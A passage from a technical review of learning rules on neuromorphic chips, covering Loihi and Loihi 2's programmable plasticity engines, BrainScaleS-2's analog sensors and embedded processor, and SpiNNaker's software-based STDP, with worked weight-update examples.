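| Step 12 | Input, step 10 | −0/8 = 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Step 16 | Output, step 15 | +50/8 = +6.25 | 56.25 | 56 (75% chance) or 57 (25%) |
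| Step 40 | Input, step 40 | −18/8 = −2.25 | 53.75, if the weight was 56 | 54 (75%) or 53 (25%) |

The probabilities in the last column come from stochastic rounding, in which a number's fractional part sets the probability of rounding up. After both updates, the weight has a 62.5% chance of being 54 and an 18.75% chance each of being 53 or 55. The average is 54, close to the exact result.

Stochastic (random) rounding keeps small changes from disappearing. Suppose a weight is 50 and each pairing of spikes should raise it by 0.25. Ordinary rounding would leave it at 50 however often the pairing occurred. Stochastic rounding raises it by 1 in about a quarter of cases, so the long-run average is right. *Online Few-shot Gesture Learning on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2020) reports that Loihi rounds both weights and traces this way, to 7 bits for traces and to a user-chosen precision for weights.

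Storing a weight in fewer bits makes the steps coarser. Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues (2021) explain in *Brian2Loihi* that a 6-bit weight can only be a multiple of 4, so the chip would load a weight of 50 as 48 and then change it in steps of 4. If a weight can be positive or negative, one bit stores the sign, so an 8-bit weight changes in steps of 2.

The result also depends on the epoch length. With an epoch of 50 steps, both input spikes would fall in the same epoch, and the result could differ from the formula. A shorter epoch follows spike timing more closely but makes the engine run more often.

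Michaelis and colleagues compared their software emulator with a real Loihi chip. Without learning, the two produced identical spikes in a network of 500 neurons over 100,000 time steps. In a test of one synapse with STDP, the weights differed slightly because the researchers did not know the details of the chip's random number generator. The differences stayed at a constant level over 100,000 steps, and the emulator reproduced the overall shape of the STDP curve. The chip repeated the same rounding when they reran the same network configuration, so a learning run can be repeatable on Loihi even if outside researchers cannot reproduce it exactly in software.

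### Keeping a change until the reward arrives

Loihi can keep an eligibility trace, the fading record of proposed weight changes, in the synapse's tag until a reward arrives. Davies writes the rule in two parts:

new T = T − A₋·x₀·y₁ + A₊·x₁·y₀ − B·T

new W = W + C·r₁·T

The first line applies STDP to the tag and adds a term that makes the tag fade. The second line changes the weight only when a reward or punishment arrives, because otherwise r₁ is 0, which makes the product 0.

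With the same three spikes, a tag starting at 0, B = 1/16 and C = 1, the output spike raises the tag to 6.25 on average at the end of step 16. Over the next six epochs the tag fades to 4.24, and the second input spike then subtracts 2.25, leaving about 2. The weight is still 50. If a reward of 1 comes in the following epoch, the weight rises to about 52, while a punishment of −1 lowers it to about 48. If neither comes, the tag fades and the weight stays at 50.

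The tag needs up to 8 extra bits in every synapse, whereas the spike traces belong to neurons, which are far fewer.

### What the engine cannot calculate

On the first Loihi, the learning engine, the sum-of-products form and the list of readable values are fixed in silicon. Users can choose which synapse variable to change, which values to multiply, the constants, the trace decay, the epoch length and each synapse's profile. They can also build a simple threshold into a rule. For example, sgn(W − 40) is positive for weights above 40 and negative for weights below it, so the rule can treat strong and weak synapses differently.

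But a rule for one synapse cannot read the weight of another, and the engine has no general division. Both limits matter for a common operation called normalisation, which keeps a neuron's weights from growing without limit. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* describes a learning method that stores examples of objects as the input weights of individual neurons. In its original form, the method updates a neuron's list of weights, w, by

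new w = (w + α·r·x) / ‖w + α·r·x‖

where x is the list of inputs, α is the learning rate and r is +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. The double bars mean the length of the list, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries. The new value of every weight therefore depends on all the others. Loihi's embedded processors could read, rescale and rewrite the whole list, but this would interrupt the cores and add delay after every update.

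Hajizada and colleagues, who wrote the paper, replaced the division with an approximation. If w and x both have length 1 and α is small, the length of w + α·r·x is close to 1 + α·r·y, where y is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Dividing by 1 + α·r·y is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − α·r·y. After dropping the terms that contain α², the change in each weight is

Δw = α·r·(x − y·w)

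This fits the engine because each synapse needs only its own weight and input, plus values from the receiving neuron. The neuron already calculates y when it adds up its inputs.

For example, suppose a neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 receives inputs of 0.8 and 0.6 and answers correctly. The weighted sum of its inputs, y, is 0.96. With a learning rate of 0.1, the original rule changes the weights to 0.6202 and 0.7844. The approximation changes them to 0.6224 and 0.7832, which keeps the length of the weight vector within 0.1% of 1.

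The approximation needed one correction. After wrong answers, when r is −1, a list of weights that was slightly too long would become longer with each mistake. Hajizada and colleagues therefore changed the rule to

Δw = α·(r·x − |r|·y·w)

so that the second term always shortens the list. A neuron that makes a mistake now responds a little more weakly until later correct answers restore its length.

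So far they have run the full rule only in simulation. On the Loihi 2 chip, the network writes each example into a neuron's weights once and never adjusts them, which the paper attributes to current software limitations. In simulation, the full rule also scored 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points lower with 8-bit weights than with high-precision ones, because most updates soon became smaller than the smallest change an 8-bit weight can register.

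### What Loihi 2 changed

The approximate rule needs the numerical value of y, which the first Loihi cannot supply directly. Its traces record only spike times, so the learning engine cannot read the total input a neuron has just received. Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, published when Loihi 2 launched in 2021, describes several changes that give the engine more information.

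The first Loihi offered a single neuron model with adjustable settings. On Loihi 2, the user writes the neuron's behaviour in microcode, with instructions for arithmetic, comparisons and jumps between parts of the program. A neuron program can write its own post-synaptic traces, so it can put y directly into the trace that the learning engine reads.

Spikes can also carry a whole number of up to 32 bits, although 8 bits are usually enough. Intel calls these graded spikes. When a graded spike arrives, the core can replace the sending neuron's trace with the spike's number. In the two-input example, the inputs 0.8 and 0.6 could arrive as 102 and 77, on a scale where 128 stands for 1. On the first Loihi, a neuron would need a series of ordinary spikes to represent either number.

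The third factor also became more specific. The first Loihi sent reward signals to groups of synapses, but on Loihi 2 each receiving neuron can calculate its own third factor and use it in the rules for its synapses. This matters for learning from correct answers, because the error may differ from neuron to neuron.

| | Loihi | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron behaviour | One model with adjustable settings | User-written program |
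| Spikes | On or off | Can carry a whole number |
| Traces of the sending neuron | Decaying record of spikes | Can also take their value from a graded spike |
| Traces of the receiving neuron | Decaying record of spikes | Can also take a value from the neuron's program |
| Third factor | Reward signal for a group of synapses | Separate value for each receiving neuron |
| Form of the learning rule | Sum of products | Sum of products |

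The last row is the same for both chips. Each Loihi 2 synapse still has a weight, delay and tag, with access to two traces of the sending neuron and three of the receiving neuron. *Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* describes Loihi 2's plasticity hardware as more flexible but still able to run the first chip's learning dynamics. Intel's main change was to let programs prepare the rule's input values.

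In Hajizada and colleagues' network, the neuron program makes a decision that the learning engine would otherwise have to make. Each neuron that stores an example has an identity number. The neuron sets its third factor to +1 when the feedback spike carries that number, to −1 when the spike carries the negative of that number, and to 0 otherwise. The engine then only has to multiply by the third factor.

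### Reading synapses that will not change

Multiplying by 0 prevents a weight change, but the engine still does the calculation. Hajizada and colleagues measured this on Loihi 2 with a network of 1,280 inputs and 300 neurons, each able to store one example, connected by 384,000 learning-enabled synapses. Only one neuron should learn from any given image, so at most 1,280 synapses need new weights. The engine nevertheless reads all 384,000 at every learning epoch and calculates a change of zero for the rest, so updating one neuron took as long as updating all 300.

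This happens because Loihi 2 can use only the sending neuron's activity to decide which synapses to read. The engine applies information about the receiving neuron, including its third factor, after reading the synapse. In this network, Intel's compiler also set the engine to go through every learning-enabled synapse at each epoch, whether or not its input had spiked.

The engine's sweep read some synapses that could never learn. In Lava, a neuron cannot have both learning-enabled and static synapses, so the network's 90,300 connections for competition between neurons and for feedback had to be learning-enabled too, with a rule that changes nothing.

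Running the learning engine less often was the effective way to save time. Using one learning epoch per image instead of one per time step made the learning phase nearly 20 times shorter and the processing of the whole image 5.6 times faster. This worked well because each image took 20 time steps and needed only one round of learning. A rule that depended on the exact order of many spikes would be less suited to such a long epoch.

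Sweeping through the synapses in order lets Intel use simpler memory than IBM's learning core of 2011, which needed special memory with fast access by both row and column. The engine can check each receiving neuron's spikes and traces as it reaches the synapse, so it does not need to look up a whole column when a neuron fires. However, it reads many synapses unnecessarily. Hajizada and colleagues recommend that future engines use the activity of both the sending and receiving neurons, along with the third factor, to decide which synapses to read.

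### Intel's case for local, programmable rules

Davies calls local learning rules essential for efficient scaling. To update a synapse, a learning engine needs only that synapse's variables and information about the two neurons it connects, so each core can update its synapses independently, and adding cores also adds learning engines. In Intel's test of a graph search on 32 Loihi chips, the time spent on learning in each step fell as the network spread across more cores. Communication limited the benefit, because the time spent on spikes first fell and then rose.

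Because the learning rule is programmable, researchers with different theories of learning can use the same chip. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Self-Learning Microarchitecture* (Davies, 2018) claims that Loihi supports many of the plasticity mechanisms under study in neuroscience and can learn from labelled examples, unlabelled data, rewards or a single example. The STDP, triplet, delay and reward rules support part of this claim, since they all run on the same circuit, but they do not show that a rule will work well on a practical task.

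Intel also points to demonstrations in which Loihi learned new smells and gestures and adapted the control of a robot arm. More recently, Hajizada and colleagues' network on Loihi 2 used much less energy per learning step than the same method on an Nvidia Jetson board. Loihi 2 performed more operations than the Jetson but used less energy because each operation ran at low power next to the memory that held the weight.

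### Are local rules of this form too narrow?

Researchers who tried to train networks on the first Loihi ran into the narrow programmability that Pehle and colleagues criticise. *In-Hardware Learning of Multilayer Spiking Neural Networks on a Neuromorphic Processor* (2021) attributes Loihi's lack of a method for training several layers from labelled examples on the chip partly to the constrained form of the learning rule, and also to limited precision and restrictions on connections between cores. A more flexible rule alone would therefore not have solved the problem.

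In *On-chip Few-shot Learning with Surrogate Gradient Descent on a Neuromorphic Processor*, Stewart, Orchard and colleagues wanted Loihi to learn hand gestures from a few examples, using a rule related to backpropagation. The restriction made this difficult because the rule needs a separate error for each output neuron, but each core had only four reward variables.

They got around this by turning errors into spikes. Each output neuron received an extra compartment, a part with its own running total, which fired faster or slower depending on the neuron's error. The trace of those spikes then served as the error value. Traces cannot be negative, however, while errors can. Stewart and colleagues therefore made the compartment fire at a steady rate when the error was zero and subtracted the average trace that this produced. The final rule was

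Δw = C·(y₁·(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ − x₂)

which becomes four simple products when multiplied out. The difference x₂ − x₁ stands in for a more complicated trace that rises and then falls, which Loihi does not provide.

With this workaround, the error was zero only on average, so the weights kept fluctuating even when the output was correct. Stewart and colleagues also left out a factor that stops weights from growing without limit, which they considered acceptable for training on a few examples. The network recognised 52.2% of test gestures after one example of each of 11 gestures, and 64.7% after 14 examples. A software version with the same pre-trained layers scored 20.1% and 61.8%. Only the output layer learned on the chip, and the earlier layers had already been trained offline on the same 11 gestures, so the experiment does not show that Loihi could learn the task from scratch.

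*Emulating Brain-like Rapid Learning in Neuromorphic Edge Computing* describes another way around the restriction. At each learning epoch, a program on one of Loihi's x86 processors calculates the error and writes it into the receiving neuron's trace. The learning engine changes the weight by the product of the error, the learning rate and a trace of the input. Between training examples, the program writes 0 instead of an error. This method allows more flexibility in how the error is calculated, but part of the learning runs as firmware on a processor that all the chip's cores share and that also handles other tasks.

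Intel acknowledged in 2021 that many promising applications needed more than Loihi's neuron models and learning rules could easily provide, and it developed Loihi 2 in response. A neuron on Loihi 2 can calculate its own signed error and pass it to its synapses, so users no longer need four shared reward variables, a steady background of error spikes or an x86 program for that step. Intel expected this to support approximations of backpropagation, including in larger networks than the first chip could handle.

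This addresses the shortage of error signals well, but there is less evidence that it makes learning across many layers practical. Hajizada and colleagues' network learns only in its final layer, after a fixed network on a conventional computer has processed the images. They believe it is the first system on Loihi 2 to learn continuously from one example at a time, although researchers had had access to the chip for years.

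Loihi 2 keeps the limits on what a rule can do at each synapse. A neuron program can compare values and choose between several actions, but the learning engine still applies a sum of products to each synapse separately. A rule that ranks all of a neuron's weights, or removes the weakest connection and creates another elsewhere, has to run at least partly on another processor.

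## Analog sensors and an embedded processor: BrainScaleS-2

On BrainScaleS-2, a learning rule is a program that runs on an embedded processor, the plasticity processing unit (PPU). Analog circuits in the synapses measure how closely input and output spikes follow each other, and the PPU reads these measurements and calculates new weights. Heidelberg University calls this combination hybrid plasticity. The rule does not need a fixed form such as Loihi's sum of products, but it depends on analog circuits that vary from synapse to synapse and on a processor that has to keep up with a very fast network.

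### A network made of voltages and currents

On the three digital chips, a neuron's membrane potential is a number. On BrainScaleS-2 it is an actual voltage on a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Spikes add or remove charge, and some of the charge leaks away. In the neuron's simplest setting, the voltage below the threshold follows

C · dV/dt = −g · (V − E) + I

where V is the voltage, C is the capacitance, g sets the strength of the leak, E is the voltage towards which the leak pulls, and I is the current from the synapses. Pehle and colleagues stress that nothing on the chip solves this equation. The circuit simply behaves that way, which is why they call it a physical model. Users can also enable a term that makes the voltage shoot up near the threshold, and an adaptation current that responds to the neuron's recent activity.

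Electronic components of this size react within microseconds, whereas nerve cells take milliseconds. The network therefore runs about 1,000 times faster than biology, so a day of biological time takes 86 seconds. All the circuits work at once, and the speed doesn't fall as the network grows or becomes more active. A software simulation can pause while it calculates weight changes, but the analog neurons keep running while the processor calculates theirs.

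The chip has 512 neurons and four blocks of synapses with 256 rows and 128 columns each, or 131,072 synapses in total. Input spikes travel along the rows, and each column delivers its current to one neuron, so every neuron has 256 synapses. A synapse has 16 bits of digital memory: six for the weight, six for the address of the sending neuron it responds to, and four for adjusting its analog sensor. The weight has no sign because the user sets each row to either excite or inhibit.

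Each of the two PPUs serves half of the chip. Each has a general-purpose part, which runs C++ programs, and a vector unit, which applies one instruction to 128 eight-bit numbers at once. An FPGA (a separate chip with reconfigurable circuits) controls the timing of each experiment and gives the PPUs extra memory.

### From a pair of spikes to a new weight

Friedmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2016) describe a weight update in detail in *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System*. They worked with a prototype of 64 neurons and 2,048 synapses, and the full-size chip uses the same scheme.

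A weight update begins in the synapse's correlation sensor. When an input spike arrives, the sensor resets a capacitor and starts to charge it with a constant current. When the neuron next fires, the capacitor's voltage shows how much time has passed. A transistor whose current depends exponentially on its control voltage converts this delay into the factor exp(−Δt/τ) from the STDP formula, and the sensor adds the result to a stored total. An output spike followed by an input spike adds to a separate total in the same way. The weight does not change while the totals accumulate, so they serve as an eligibility trace.

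The PPU then works through the synapses row by row. Analog-to-digital converters at the edge of the array convert both totals for every synapse in the row into numbers from 0 to 255. The PPU reads these numbers along with the current weights. Its program can also use firing rates, membrane voltages or a reward signal from outside the chip. The PPU then calculates the new weights, writes them into the synapses' digital memory and resets the totals.

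In the running STDP example, the input spikes now arrive at 10 and 40 µs instead of milliseconds, the neuron fires at 15 µs, and the time constant is 20 µs. Suppose that a pair of spikes with no delay adds 0.25 V to a total, the value in Friedmann and colleagues' idealised simulation, and that the converter divides a range of 1 V into 256 levels. If the PPU reads the synapse once, after the last spike, the update runs as follows:

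| Time on the chip | Event | Total for input before output | Total for output before input | Stored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µs | Input spike | 0 V | 0 V | 50 |
| 15 µs | Output spike, 5 µs later | 0.195 V | 0 V | 50 |
| 40 µs | Input spike, 25 µs later | 0.195 V | 0.072 V | 50 |
| After 40 µs | Converter reads the totals | 50 | 18 | 50 |
| After 40 µs | PPU adds (50 − 18)/8 = 4 | Reset | Reset | 54 |

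The synapse stores 54, the closest six-bit value to the exact result. A programmer could switch to soft bounds by changing one line of the program. The new line could divide the difference of 32 by 128 and multiply the result by 13, the distance from the starting weight of 50 to the six-bit maximum of 63. The weight would then rise by 3.25, and the synapse would store 53.

Each time an input spike reaches the synapse, a digital-to-analog converter produces a current pulse about 4 ns long whose height depends on the new weight. On the prototype, Friedmann and colleagues measured an average step of 11.5 nA per unit of weight, so raising the weight from 50 to 54 raises the current by about 46 nA, or 8%. The steps were uneven, partly because of a layout error that the team discovered only after sending the design to the factory. The current deviated from a straight line by about one unit on average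 and by nearly five at most.

The gain in this example is much higher than in their chip measurements, where 32 repeated pairs produced an average signal of about 600 mV when the input came first. Each pair therefore added roughly 19 mV, or five converter levels. Their learning program also ignored differences of 10 levels or less, to keep noise from changing the weights. With that gain and threshold, the weight would stay at 50 after the three spikes in the example and would change only after several such pairings. Laboratory experiments on STDP also repeat each pairing dozens of times, so this isn't necessarily a drawback.

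The sensor is a fixed circuit that measures only the delay between neighbouring spikes, so it supports nearest-neighbour but not all-to-all interaction. Users can adjust its time constant and gain, but they cannot program it to record a different kind of timing.

### Why Heidelberg moved the rule into software

Heidelberg's first-generation system, BrainScaleS-1, left much less to software and is much larger. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes a 20 cm silicon wafer with 384 connected chips, and *Constructive community race* (2025) reports 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million plastic synapses on one wafer module.

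In BrainScaleS-1, circuits on the chip measured spike timing and calculated the new weight using configurable tables. Users could adjust the size of the weight changes by editing the tables, but the rule remained a form of STDP. They couldn't add a reward signal, make a weight depend on a neuron's average firing rate, or combine such signals in a new formula.

In *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) call this inflexibility the main shortcoming of the first generation. The team had taken the STDP circuits from an earlier chip and regarded them as a weakness from the start. They already had hybrid plasticity in mind as a remedy, but BrainScaleS-1 used a 180 nm process, in which a processor would have taken too much space from the neurons and synapses. BrainScaleS-2 uses a 65 nm process, in which the same digital circuit needs about an eighth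 of the area with ideal scaling.

An outside computer could in principle have run other rules for BrainScaleS-1, but Pehle and colleagues report that the system had no processor link with short, predictable delays, and that its even higher speed made the problem worse. This made it difficult to run experiments in which a network interacts with its environment. A processor next to the synapses avoids the delay and, because each chip processes its own measurements, a bottleneck in larger systems.

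### A learning program that can reconfigure the chip

The PPU can change more than synaptic weights. Its vector unit can directly access the weights and addresses of the synapses, and its general-purpose part can also use the configuration bus, the shared connection that carries settings to the rest of the chip. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) states that this allows the processor to reconfigure all other components during an experiment. Friedmann and colleagues had already designed the prototype so that the PPU could change every modifiable parameter of the chip.

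For each neuron, these settings include 24 analog values, such as the threshold, reset voltage and leak strength, and 80 configuration bits that enable or disable parts of the circuit. A program could therefore make a neuron less excitable by lowering its weights, raising its threshold or disconnecting its inputs. The program can also change which neurons send spikes to which others, so a learning rule can rewire the network.

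Loihi's learning engine can write only the weight, delay and tag of each synapse. BrainScaleS-2, by contrast, has no comparable circuit that separates learning from general reconfiguration, so the program determines what a learning rule changes, and the same program can do other jobs between updates. In one of Pehle and colleagues' experiments, the PPU simulated a bee's flight and surroundings, fed sensory signals to the spiking network and made the weight changes that the network used to keep track of the way home.

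The PPU can observe less of the chip than it can change. Spilger, Müller and Schemmel (2024), in *Integrating programmable plasticity in experiment descriptions for analog neuromorphic hardware*, explain that a program can read how many times each neuron has spiked, but not when. For timing, it relies on the sensors in the synapses. These sensors measure neighbouring pairs of spikes, so they don't record some of the timings that rules such as triplet STDP need.

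Spilger and colleagues also built software that lets users describe a network and its learning rule together. The user writes the rule as a C++ function, names the neurons and synapses it may access, and sets the intervals at which it runs. The software locates these neurons and synapses on the chip and compiles everything into one program, which takes about two seconds. When the experiment starts, the FPGA sends a signal that synchronises the PPU with the network.

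### The case for hybrid plasticity

Heidelberg's argument starts from the time that learning takes. Spikes last milliseconds, but lasting changes in a brain can take hours or longer, so researchers who want to study them need simulations of very long periods. Pehle and colleagues say that software usually can't match a thousandfold speedup even for small to medium-sized networks with plasticity. At that speed, a processor can't handle every pair of spikes individually either. They estimate that each synapse makes tens of thousands of timing measurements per second in a moderately large network. Across 131,072 synapses, that comes to several billion a second. (The paper gives a total of several trillion, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

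The analog sensors do this repetitive work in parallel, and the PPU reads only the accumulated results. This division of labor also limits the chip area used for learning, because only the sensor has to be in every synapse. The number of converters grows with the number of columns, and most of the PPU exists only once per array. IBM's 2011 learning core also saved area by sharing its learning circuits between synapses, but its learning rule was hard-wired.

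Using the bee network, Pehle and colleagues took about 14 minutes to test many settings of the neurons that track the bee's position, and about 12 hours to run 200 rounds of simulated evolution with 1,000 individuals each. At biological speed, these experiments would have taken 9.6 days and 448 days. These figures don't compare the chip with the best available simulation on a conventional computer, which might also run such a small network faster than real time.

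Another experiment shows why fast learning can be useful even when the rule is simple. On a prototype, a rule based on STDP continually adjusted a network's weights to keep its activity within a suitable range. When the researchers changed the strength of the input, the rule brought the network into a state with a longer or shorter memory of past input. The change to a shorter memory took 50 weight updates and 50 ms, and the change back took 500 updates and 500 ms. In biological time, these are 50 seconds and more than 8 minutes.

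There is stronger evidence for flexibility than for speed. By changing only the program, Friedmann and colleagues made the same synapses follow several different rules. One strengthened synapses whatever the order of the spikes, another weakened them, a third responded only when the input came first, and a fourth pushed weights towards one of two stable values. More recent programs have determined weight changes using rewards, firing rates and small artificial neural networks. One of the reward-based programs learned to play a version of Pong.

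The PPU can in principle also perform operations that Loihi's engine can't, such as normalising a neuron's weights. Its vector unit can read all the weights and its general-purpose part has a divider, so a program could use the original formula instead of the approximation that Hajizada and colleagues needed on Loihi 2. But it would have to divide separately for each neuron, which would be slow.

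Friedmann and colleagues also argue, much as Galluppi and colleagues do for SpiNNaker, that a programmable chip can help researchers find out which learning rule works. This is persuasive for a research platform, which is how Heidelberg primarily presents BrainScaleS-2, but less so for a product with a settled learning rule, where the unused flexibility would still take up area and power.

### No two synapses are quite alike

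Transistors vary slightly in manufacture. This rarely matters in a digital circuit, where a signal only has to count as 0 or 1, but it changes the result in an analog circuit. Two BrainScaleS-2 neurons with identical settings can therefore have different thresholds and leak at different rates. Their properties can also drift with temperature and time.

Calibration deals with much of the problem. A program measures how an individual neuron behaves, adjusts its settings, and repeats this until the neuron matches the target. The PPUs can do this themselves, so calibration time doesn't increase with the number of chips. Pehle and colleagues show that neurons with the same settings vary widely before calibration and cluster around the intended values afterwards. In a demanding test, all 128 neurons they tried could produce regular bursts of spikes at the same time.

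The sensors that measure spike timing also vary. Across three prototype chips, Friedmann and colleagues found that the width of the STDP curve averaged 30 µs with a standard deviation of 10 µs. The response to input-before-output pairs averaged 600 mV with a standard deviation of 180 mV, or 30% of the mean. In the worked example, the weight would rise to 55 instead of 54 if the synapse's sensor were 30% more sensitive than average, and to only 53 if it were 30% less sensitive.

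The researchers had not yet used the sensors' four calibration bits when they measured these figures, so calibrated sensors should be more accurate. Repeated measurements of the same synapse differed by only about 8 mV, so most of the error is constant and can be corrected. However, the measurements were made at 25 °C, and the stored totals leak faster when the chip is warmer. They leaked by 0.14 mV per millisecond at about room temperature and by 1.7 mV per millisecond at 50 °C. At 50 °C, a total could lose the contribution of an average pair of spikes in about 11 ms, or 11 seconds of biological time, though a program that reads the totals often would lose little.

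Learning can compensate for some variation by itself. If a synapse produces too much current for its stored weight, the neuron fires differently, the sensors register the change, and the rule may adjust the weight. But STDP can't detect sensor errors, because it has no other measurement to compare the readings with. Friedmann and colleagues therefore recommend rules that also use a reward, which indicates whether the network behaved well, independently of the sensor readings.

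Variation between analog circuits can even be useful. In *Sequence Learning with Analog Neuromorphic Multi-Compartment Neurons and On-Chip Structural STDP*, Dietrich, Spilger and colleagues (2025) adapted a network that learns sequences. The original software network needs artificial differences between its neurons, but on BrainScaleS-2 the natural differences between circuits could replace them. Networks that represent information in the timing of spikes often struggle with analog noise, so the researchers redesigned this one to work without exact spike times. It learned the test sequences reliably, in some cases faster than the simulated original. This result shows only that a suitable network can tolerate the chip's variation.

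Calibration doesn't make BrainScaleS-2 chips interchangeable at the level of individual spikes. Unlike TrueNorth, BrainScaleS-2 won't match a simulator spike for spike. Weights learned on one chip may also compensate for small differences between its circuits, and copying the weights to another chip doesn't reproduce those differences.

### Can the processor keep up?

The PPU is flexible because it runs programs, but programs take time, and the network meanwhile runs a thousand times faster than biology. Friedmann and colleagues simulated STDP updates on their prototype with a processor clock of 500 MHz. Each row of 64 synapses took 747 ns, including 560 ns for the converters. A pass through all 32 rows took 24 µs, which allows about 42 updates of every synapse per second of biological time. Biological neurons typically fire 1 to 15 times a second, so this rate seems sufficient.

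On the full-size chip, each PPU serves 256 rows. If each row took the same time, a full pass would take 191 µs, allowing only about 5 updates per biological second. In experiments, the prototype ran at 97.5 MHz, about a fifth of the simulated speed.

Spilger and colleagues measured a different rule on the full-size chip. It raised a neuron's input weights one step if the neuron was firing too slowly and lowered them one step if it was firing too fast. The rule brought 512 neurons to the target rate, but it took at least 2.28 µs per synapse, roughly 200 times as long as the simulated STDP update. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the program had to fetch firing rates over the configuration bus and ran within a general framework instead of code written for one purpose. Even so, at that speed, updating only 512 synapses takes more than a millisecond, or a second of biological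 time.

In the same test, the rule also typically started about 10 µs late, which is half the STDP time constant in the worked example. If several rules compete for the processor and one of them misses several scheduled runs, the software performs only the most recent. Such delays matter less because the sensors keep accumulating spike pairs in the meantime. This does not help a rule that must act at an exact moment, a problem Spilger and colleagues list among the limits of the hybrid approach. They add that the vector unit saves time only when many synapses follow the same rule.

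Memory is also limited. Each PPU serves 65,536 synapses and has 16 KiB of its own memory for programs and data. Storing one extra byte per synapse, similar to the tag on Loihi, would take 64 KiB. The PPU can use the FPGA's much larger memory, but access takes longer.

In *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware*, Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) tested how far careful programming can overcome these limits. They chose a rule from neuroscience in which a synapse's change fades within hours unless strong stimulation makes it permanent. The change is determined by the amount of calcium in the receiving cell, which rises with each spike and then decays. On the chip, a neuron's adaptation current behaves almost the same way, so they used it to represent calcium and had the PPU calculate the slower processes.

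A published simulation of this rule updates the synapse every 0.2 ms, which corresponds to 0.2 µs on the chip, too fast for the PPU. Atoui and colleagues found that the rule still worked with steps of up to 100 µs and chose 50 µs, 250 times the original. They also had to store the variables as 8-bit integers, and they used stochastic rounding, as Loihi does, to keep slow changes from being lost.

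They tested four stimulation patterns, each with 100 different spike sequences. On average, the synapse's calculated weight closely matched a software simulation with the same coarse time step. The spread matched too, except under strong high-frequency stimulation, where the chip's results varied more. However, they tested only one synapse, which they kept so weak that the receiving neuron did not fire, and the program never wrote the calculated weight into it. They showed that the PPU can calculate a complicated rule from analog measurements, but not that a network can learn with it.

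The high speed creates a separate problem for devices that interact with the physical world. A robot arm or a camera can't run a thousand times faster to match the chip. Pehle and colleagues built a small machine driven by the fast actuators found in hard disks, and a network on BrainScaleS-2 steered its light sensor towards the brightest point on a screen. The machine's movements still took around 10 ms, which is 10 seconds in the network's time. Hybrid plasticity suits simulated environments better, since the PPU can run them at the network's speed.

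A single BrainScaleS-2 chip also remains small, and *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) proposes a way to connect many of them. Each additional chip would add sensors, converters and PPUs, so the capacity for local learning would grow with the network. Communication between chips would still delay learning rules that need information from several of them, and the analog neurons would keep running during the delay.

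## Learning as ordinary software: SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2

Each SpiNNaker chip contains small general-purpose processors and no learning circuit. A learning rule is part of the C program that a processor runs, so researchers can change any part of the rule by editing the program. But a processor can access a weight only briefly, after an input spike arrives, so Manchester's programmers had to rearrange the STDP computation to make it run efficiently.

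### How a core handles a spike

*sPyNNaker* (Rhodes, Bogdan and colleagues, 2018) describes the SpiNNaker chip and the software package that runs spiking networks on it. Each of the chip's 18 ARM cores runs at 200 MHz and has 32 KB of local memory for its program and 64 KB for data. The cores share 128 MB of external memory. A core can read a 32-bit word from its own memory in about 5 ns, but a direct read from the external memory takes more than 100 ns. Each core therefore has a separate circuit that copies whole blocks at about 10 ns per word while the processor does other work.

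A core typically simulates a few hundred neurons, whose membrane potentials fit easily into local memory, but their synapses take up too much space. Knight and Furber (2016), in *Synapse-Centric Mapping of Cortical Models to the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic Architecture*, point out that a neuron in the cortex receives about 8,000 inputs. At that rate, 256 neurons have about 2 million synapses, which take up 8 MB at 4 bytes each. The software therefore keeps the synapses in external memory, in a table with one row for each input neuron. Each row lists that neuron's synapses onto the neurons of one core.

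When an input neuron fires, a small packet carrying its identity number reaches the core. The core interrupts its other work, puts the number in a queue, looks up the address of the matching row and starts copying the row into local memory. When the copy finishes, the core goes through the row one synapse at a time and adds each weight to the receiving neuron's input for the time step set by the synapse's delay. If the synapses are plastic, the core calculates their new weights first and then copies them back to external memory. A timer also makes the core update all its neurons, normally once per millisecond.

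To keep up with real time, a core has to finish all this within the 200,000 clock cycles it has each millisecond. If it falls behind, its spikes may reach the rest of the network in the wrong time step, and the software reports the overrun. Users can slow the whole network down to give the cores more time, which they can't do on BrainScaleS-2.

### Waiting for the next input spike

Textbook STDP causes the same conflict between rows and columns on SpiNNaker as on IBM's 2011 learning core. When an input spike arrives, the core has just fetched the row of synapses it needs to update. When a neuron fires, its synapses are spread over as many rows as it has inputs, and strengthening them immediately could take 8,000 separate transfers. IBM solved this problem with special memory cells, but SpiNNaker uses ordinary memory, so the Manchester team had to solve it in software.

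Jin, Rast and colleagues implemented spike-timing-dependent plasticity on SpiNNaker by calculating every weight change when an input spike arrives (*Implementing Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity on SpiNNaker Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2010). The core keeps a record of recent output spikes in local memory. When the next input spike brings a row of synaptic weights into local memory, the core makes the changes that those output spikes should have caused. Jin and colleagues call this the deferred event-driven model.

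Their first version had to wait longer than that because of how SpiNNaker handles delays. A packet crosses the machine in microseconds, and the receiving core then adds the biological delay of several milliseconds. When the packet arrives, the core therefore doesn't yet have a complete record of the output spikes just before and after the delayed input. *Implementing STDP on SpiNNaker*, a set of slides by the same group, explains that the calculation waits until the record covers the whole time window. Later software treats most of the delay as arising on the receiving neuron's side of the synapse. Output spikes then take at least as long to reach the synapse as input spikes do, so the core can process an input spike immediately.

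Knight and Furber describe this later version in detail, and it handles the running STDP example as follows.

| Time | Event | Action of the core | Weight in external memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | Input spike | Fetches the row, applies the weight of 50, records the spike in the row's header and writes the row back | 50 |
| 15 ms | Output spike | Adds the spike to the neuron's list in local memory | 50 |
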